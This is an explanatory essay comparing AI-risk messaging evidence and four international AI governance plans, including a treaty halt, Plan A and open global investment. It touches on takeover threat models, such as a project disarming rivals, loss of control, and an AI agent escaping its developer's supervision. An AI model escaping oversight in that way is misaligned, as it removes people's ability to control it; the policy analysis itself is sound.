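The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer to home | +2.3 points |
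| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information | Alarming descriptions of the consequences | +12.1% |
| Pages of work completed to plant trees (0–8) | None | No increase, and several interventions reduced it |

The first two effects are small partly because there was little room for improvement. Without any intervention, belief already averaged about 86 out of 100 and policy support about 72.

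Participants searched pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page completed. The alarming message had increased sharing the most, but it was one of four interventions that seemed to make participants do less of this work. It also lowered support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change.

Perhaps frightened people felt that planting a tree was pointless. Participants may also have had less patience left, because the interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest. After the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Whatever the cause, a campaign that judges its messages by how often people share them could pick one that discourages actions that take more effort than sharing a fact.

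Later American experiments also found that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, first retested three well-known kinds of message on 3,216 people and found little evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most-cited kinds on 13,544 people. Six changed attitudes by 1 to 4 points, with similar effects across political parties. None increased donations to environmental causes.

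Goldwert and colleagues had more success with actions that take money or effort. A message about keeping America's natural treasures pure and sacred raised donations by 7% of the maximum. An appeal to patriotism increased the share of people who wrote to their representative from 41% to about 47%, and the researchers delivered the letters. Many of their interventions asked participants to write about their own experiences or values, which may have engaged people more than reading alone.

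The message that most increased public and political advocacy described successful campaigns and told people that joining in could make them happier. It raised public advocacy, such as joining groups and sharing videos, by 10 points and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up analyses suggested that it worked mainly by convincing people that collective action could succeed. Neither a message about side benefits nor one that paired frightening facts with solutions did best on any of the four main measures.

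### Extinction and present harms

In AI, much of the argument has been about which risks to emphasise. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had also worried that stories about superintelligence could distract people from more pressing problems. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies, whose existing products cause the present harms.

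In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. All three experiments included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

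The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows those ratings.

| Study | Question about immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
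|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| 2 | How serious would they be? (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| 3 | Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | Can AI cause them? (1–10) | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| 3 | How serious would they be? (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, three or four of those tests would be expected to reach statistical significance by chance. The only negative effect in the table did not appear again in the third and largest study. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about extinction.

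These results are good evidence against the idea that readers who worry more about extinction worry less about everything else. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, argues more broadly that concerns about AI tend to reinforce each other. But the experiments are weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for job losses, even if its members have become more worried about both.

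In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction fails to move people to act. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend emphasising nearby harms, such as losing a job or damage to mental health.

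This fits the local votes on data centres, where anger about bills and pollution led to binding bans, though those bans did not make any AI model safer. A campaign about jobs might win compensation for workers but leave developers free to train models that nobody can control. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction therefore need to consider both how many people a popular message would mobilise and which laws it would help to pass.

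### Public opinion in 2026

American opinion is already fairly negative. AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026). The surveys did not assign questions at random, but their agreement makes it unlikely that one pollster's wording explains the negativity.

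The same comparison includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can worry about something they think unlikely, so this result is consistent with the lower ratings for existential risk in 2024 and doesn't show that concern has grown since then.

Many people also see both risk and opportunity in AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that concern consistently outweighed excitement in earlier American polls. But when pollsters offered "equally excited and concerned" as an answer, a substantial share of respondents chose it. These people might find a message about only risk or only opportunity less believable than one that mentions both.

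Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A warning that repeats what Americans already think might meet more resistance elsewhere. Climate research gives another reason for caution about applying American results abroad. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the best interventions for climate belief and policy support worked much better in the United States and similar countries than they did worldwide.

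### Benefits of building and benefits of restraint

The climate experiments on side benefits also apply less directly to AI. Cutting emissions produces clean air, which gives people who want it another reason to support climate policy. But a cure for cancer would come from building more capable AI, so someone who wants it soon has a reason to oppose limits on development. Promises about AI's benefits could therefore increase enthusiasm for the technology and reduce support for governing it.

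AI safeguards could have side benefits, much as climate policy can bring cleaner air. Controls that stop an AI agent from escaping its developer's supervision might also stop it from breaking into a hospital's records. Patients who care little about superintelligence could support those controls to protect their privacy. It is uncertain whether this argument would persuade many people, since similar arguments for climate policy have had mixed results.

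### Political uses of risk and opportunity

Framing AI as an opportunity can make caution seem cruel. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". Bostrom's calculations illustrate how delay can lead to deaths. But Andreessen counted the people faster progress might save without weighing them against those it might kill. The US vice-president's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" has the same weakness.

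A country can also promise others a share of AI's benefits instead of a say in governing it, as the United States did at the Security Council. Still, many governments of poorer countries talk about opportunity because their people need better medicine and faster growth, and a campaign only about danger would give them little reason to join.

Developers can cite risk to justify secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason had mattered. Some information should stay secret, such as instructions for making a pathogen, but developers can withhold it and still give evaluators the test results they need to judge whether a model is safe.

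Framing AI as a risk can also justify exclusion. In 1946 the US Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets so tightly that cooperation with Britain largely ended, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain tested its own in 1952. Restrictions on AI chips and models also protect the commercial lead of the countries imposing them, so a government that says its motive is safety would be more convincing if it accepted the same limits.

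Mentioning both risk and opportunity does not prevent these abuses. A company can defend both haste and exclusion by arguing that superintelligence is too valuable to give up and too dangerous to leave to its rivals, so the company should build it first.

### Stating both together

Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can mention extinction without making people care less about present harms. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is reasonable advice, but the experiments did not test a message covering both extinction and present harms, because each group read about only one kind of outcome.

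The climate evidence gives no good reason to replace warnings with promises. It gives more support to telling people what they can do and why it might work. Listing a technology's benefits doesn't do this, since someone who learns that AI may cure diseases still does not know how to make it safer. It is also uncertain whether a warning needs to come with a solution. In a 2011 experiment, warnings with solutions reduced scepticism about climate change among some people, while warnings without solutions increased it. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) still described psychologists as divided on the matter.

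To test a combined message about AI, researchers would need four groups: one that reads about danger, one that reads about benefits, one that reads about both, and a control group. They could then calculate whether the combination does more than its parts:

extra effect = both − danger only − benefits only + control

Suppose support for mandatory testing is 60% in the control group, 66% among people who read the warning, 58% among those who read about the benefits and 64% among those who read both. The extra effect of combining the messages is 64 − 66 − 58 + 60 = 0, so mentioning benefits lowers support by two points whether or not people also read the warning. If support after both were 68%, the extra effect would be 4 points, and the combination would work better than either message alone. Researchers should also ask participants to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator,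 and contact them again months later.

Even if the combined message lowered support by two points, public bodies would have a reason to use it. People cannot give informed consent to a risk without knowing how serious it is and what they might gain by accepting it. A campaigner may choose the most persuasive true message, but the organisers of a citizens' assembly or a referendum have a duty to tell participants about both the risk and the possible gain.

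## How complete plans settle conflicts between the aims

A government that pursues safety, participation and shared benefit together will face four main conflicts. Wide access to AI helps more people but also spreads dangerous capabilities. Consultation takes time, and AI may advance faster than people can agree. An authority strong enough to stop every reckless developer could also seize power. Delaying AI allows more time for safety research, but people go without its benefits in the meantime.

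Four published plans deal with all of these conflicts, and they do so very differently.

### The four plans

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) recommends a strategy called Plan A and describes a future in which governments adopt it. In that future, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which they could destroy one another's computing power if the deal collapsed. Larsen and colleagues don't expect governments to do all this. They wrote the story because they think most AI policies look less workable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

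The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Barnett and Scher work, favours an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for one. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but they could keep using existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

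*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom regards this as an improved version of the present situation, and offers it for comparison with other plans rather than out of strong conviction.

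The global framework from the World Internet Conference, dated November 2025 and posted to a research archive a year later, gives the United Nations the central role. A platform mandated by the General Assembly would set standards, oversee compliance and coordinate emergency responses. Poorer countries would get technology, money and training, and hearings where they could challenge how the platform makes decisions.

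| Plan | Who decides | Who gains most | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and China at first, then the countries that enforce the deal | Companies and countries now behind the leaders | Governments can detect secret projects |
| Halt | The US and China, with room for other powers | Everyone at risk, if the danger is as great as MIRI thinks | Frontier AI keeps needing many specialised chips |
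| Open global investment | Company boards, shareholders and the host government | Shareholders, then customers and taxpayers | The host government keeps its promises |
| UN framework | UN member states | Developing countries | The US and China accept UN oversight |

### Who may build and use powerful models

In Plan A, Larsen and colleagues would make all AI research public so that governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. But Scher and colleagues, who propose a halt, would prohibit much of that research because better methods let people build the same model with fewer chips.

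This worries them because their treaty lets anyone own up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, without monitoring. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would take four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. After four years of such progress, the same chips could build an equally capable model in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

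This is also the most serious criticism of Plan A. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Plan A among several proposals for restricting or pausing AI. They ask whether governments could verify such agreements and would accept the monitoring required. They expect better algorithms to eventually put superintelligence within reach of people with ordinary hardware. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate from 2029 to 2040, the operations needed would fall by a factor of about 177,000. Publishing every advance would also help secret projects.

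The argument for openness is that secrecy is more dangerous, because governments can't respond to research they don't know about. Slower development might also slow the improvement in algorithms, since researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. This is plausible, but Plan A then depends on governments gaining more from seeing the research than secret projects gain from copying it. The halt avoids that risk but has a serious drawback, because inspectors would have to question scientists and track their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

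Under open global investment, a company would choose its customers, though the host government could veto its choices. Bostrom thinks the American government might restrict sales abroad for military reasons, and perhaps even sales of the best models to its own citizens. Foreign shareholders could then profit from a model they were not allowed to use.

The UN framework does the most for countries that lack the technology. It cites an estimate that, relative to income, AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones. The World Internet Conference proposes special development funds and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building AI skills. Its plan would also help computing power, data and algorithms flow to these countries in a "controllable and secure" way. But it also calls for international controls on the same resources to prevent misuse, and does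 not specify which algorithms are safe to transfer. As with nuclear aid, it may become clear that a transfer was unsafe only after the recipient has misused it.

### Consultation and speed

Scher and colleagues would keep the council small. They argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve each change, and they would add other powerful states as needed. This is a reasonable way to run an emergency response, but a country such as Malawi would have to obey a council on which it had no seat. Speed is a good reason for a small council only at the beginning, because the treaty could last for decades, which leaves time to consult everyone else.

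Plan A also begins with an agreement between two governments and then allows eleven years before superintelligence. Publishing the research would give outsiders something to debate during that time, but reading about decisions would give them much less power than voting on them.

Bostrom would rely more on the judgement of whoever is in charge. He argues that if AI improves very quickly, governments could not manage it by writing regulations, just as they could not run a military campaign that way. Company executives would need to make many decisions themselves, perhaps while meeting regularly with officials or having government representatives inside the company. The public could protest, vote or buy shares, but these methods work slowly, so his plan offers little consultation when the most important decisions would be made.

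Under the UN framework, experts would handle routine risks, while the most serious would go to senior officials or heads of government. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that international negotiations usually take years, while AI can change within months or weeks. It therefore wants an emergency mechanism that could suspend dangerous research, stop a model's release or cut off funding.

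Bostrom's criticism of UN-led governance applies here. Writing about an earlier UN report, he warned that turning modest proposals into a capable agency could take years or decades, and that the agency might still struggle with enforcement and technical competence. The emergency mechanism is meant to address the concern about speed, but the paper does not specify who could order a suspension or by what vote. The mechanism is modeled on the World Health Organization's emergency committee, which gives advice and cannot compel governments to act. The United States has also repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, so an American developer could probably ignore a suspension order.

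### Central control and concentrated power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. Whoever ran that project could then decide how much power to give back.

Centralisation has advantages too. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares development by a joint project between countries with development by regulated private companies. The joint project would be more likely to have a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time for safety, but the project would also make abuse of power easier. Forethought tentatively prefers it to both private development and a UN-led project, because it considers the UN-led project more legitimate but less feasible.

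Plan A tries to prevent a monopoly by having many companies in several countries advance together. Larsen and colleagues fear that if the current race continues and the winner manages to control its AI, a tiny group or even one person could command the world's only superintelligences for several months. Having dozens of competitors would make that less likely, but governments would then have to monitor all of them.

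Critics of the halt worry that it would help authoritarian governments, since officials would monitor computers, training runs and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is far worse because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. To limit the danger, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

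The reply is only partly convincing. Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher had compared four possible futures and rated the risk of permanent bad government as medium both under a halt and in a future much like the present, with light regulation of private companies. They rated it as high only under an American government project to dominate AI. They also thought a halt would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, so it may still be worth having, but by their own ratings it is not clearly better than light regulation at preventing tyranny.

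Bostrom would divide power between the company and its host government, and give influential people everywhere a financial reason to defend the company's independence. He supports his claim that the plan is fair with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity.

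This is a good argument against nationalisation, but both scores are extremely unequal, and a project in which every person had the same stake would score 0. Shareholding also spreads profits more easily than control. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote and special shares with 1,000. Founders whose special shares made up 1% of the total would cast 91% of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. The voting power that Anthropic's founders plan to keep shows that this concern is realistic.

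A more basic objection is that a company run for its shareholders is badly suited to decisions that could kill people who own no shares. Bostrom answers that shareholders also have to live in the world the company creates, so they care about more than dividends. The company could also adopt a legal duty to the public, and charities or governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest. On the small influence of poor countries, he argues that the realistic alternatives, a government project or a privately held company, would probably give them even less. This argument is fair against those two alternatives but weaker against Plan A or the UN framework, which would give other countries influence without requiring them to buy it.

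One of Bostrom's suggestions could give governments much more power than shares do. Several countries would hold digital keys, and data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four approvals, any six countries could shut them down by withholding approval. Bostrom proposes this to protect foreign investors from seizure by the host government, but countries could use the same keys to stop a dangerous model.

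### Delay and benefits forgone

Larsen and colleagues think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years of July 2026. If so, waiting until 2040 would delay it by roughly 4 to 13 years. Some people would die waiting for treatments, but AI would keep improving in the meantime, so patients would still get some of the medical progress.

Scher and colleagues would prepare for a halt lasting decades, because they think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. Leaders could shorten the halt if safety research goes well. The paper suggests several conditions for ending it. One is that the field of alignment research, which tries to make an AI's goals match what people want, has years of demonstrated success. Another is agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Leaders could also require solutions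 to mass unemployment or concentrated power, though each added condition would delay the benefits further.

Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by using AI to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason not to rely on the idea, but it does not rule out using existing models to test it during a halt.

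*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), by a co-author of the MAGIC proposal, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues also have a technical reason to act early. Their treaty mainly controls training, which takes large numbers of chips. Once an existing model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it, which is far more intrusive. Rendall and colleagues report that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. The treaty may therefore need stricter controls now than it did when MIRI published it.

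Bostrom's proposal for open global investment includes no planned delay. The host government could stop work on more advanced models until they met its safety standards, and a company far ahead of its rivals could pause without losing its lead. If several companies were close together, a pause would mostly help whichever one kept going. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several, so this conflict remains largely unsettled.

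The UN framework would suspend particular projects when a serious danger appeared and let the rest continue. This gives up the fewest benefits, but it works only if testers recognise the danger in time.

### How racing affects the three aims

Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence between the United States and China, a country could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it built. These dangers differ from the three aims of governance, but the paper's arguments help show whether racing harms all three aims.

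The evidence is strongest for safety. Careful safety work slows the development of advanced AI, so each competitor has a reason to skimp on it. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of mistaking a deadly system for a safe one. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release a deadly system.

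The risk of war is harder to judge. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and Taiwan, with its chip industry, is already a source of tension. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Rendall and colleagues accept that the overall effect is very difficult to predict.

Racing probably harms participation as well. Companies and governments keep more secrets when they fear a rival, so the public has less to debate. Politicians can also reject regulation by warning that it would let a rival country win, as the Trump administration has done.

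Racing has a mixed effect on shared benefit. A country that won permanent dominance could keep the gains, and everyone would lose them in a catastrophe. Before either happens, competition can lower prices and bring new products sooner, and rival powers may offer poorer countries AI in return for their support. Racing therefore doesn't damage all three aims equally, and a government that wants cheap AI quickly might reasonably welcome some racing.

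Supporters of racing also defend it on safety grounds. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that American leaders would choose to use the lead for safety. The lead may also be too short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

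Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, judging by its public statements and behaviour. If they are right, American warnings about a race could help start one. They recommend that countries share safety research even if they can't agree on limits, because nobody gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety research would be useful under any of the four plans, so governments could begin sharing it before choosing one.

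### One scenario under all four plans

Suppose a company trains a general model that could halve the time needed to develop a new medicine, but could also guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Malawi and several other poorer countries ask for access. None of the plans addresses this exact case, but each suggests a likely response.

Under Plan A, other countries would have followed the research and could demand safeguards before release. If the model passed, companies elsewhere could use the published methods to build their own versions, so Malawi might have several suppliers. But someone could also use those methods to build a version without safeguards, and governments would have to find that project before it produced a weapon.

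Under the halt, the answer depends mainly on when and how the company trained the model. A new general model above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, so nobody, including Malawi, would get it. A model that existed before the treaty could continue to run on monitored computers, and Malawi could ask for access as a member. Researchers could still build specialised medical models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only a few times 10²¹ operations, so a similar project would not need approval. But a small biology model might help someone make a weapon even if it were far from superintelligent, so the halt would need separate rules for that danger.

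Under open global investment, the company would decide whether to sell to Malawi and at what price. It might offer the model cheaply to win public goodwill, but the American government could block the sale because of the weapons risk. Malawi could complain through diplomatic channels. If it owned shares, it could also vote against the company's policy, but its few votes would have little effect. A hospital in a rich allied country would probably get the model first.

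Under the UN framework, international testers would examine the model, and the case would go to senior officials because of the weapons risk. The officials could ask the developer to delay release while they arranged safeguards and funding for poorer countries. This framework would give Malawi its best chance of being heard, but its patients would wait longest if governments disagreed. If the American developer refused to cooperate, Malawi might not get the model even if it persuaded the officials.

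The company could reduce the conflict by keeping the model on its own computers, blocking requests about dangerous viruses and letting Malawian researchers use the model for everything else. Plan A, open global investment and the UN framework could all allow this, as could the halt if the model predated the treaty. Malawi would need an enforceable contract, since the company could otherwise withdraw access at any time. Someone would also have to decide which questions about dangerous viruses the model may answer, because some are essential for making vaccines.
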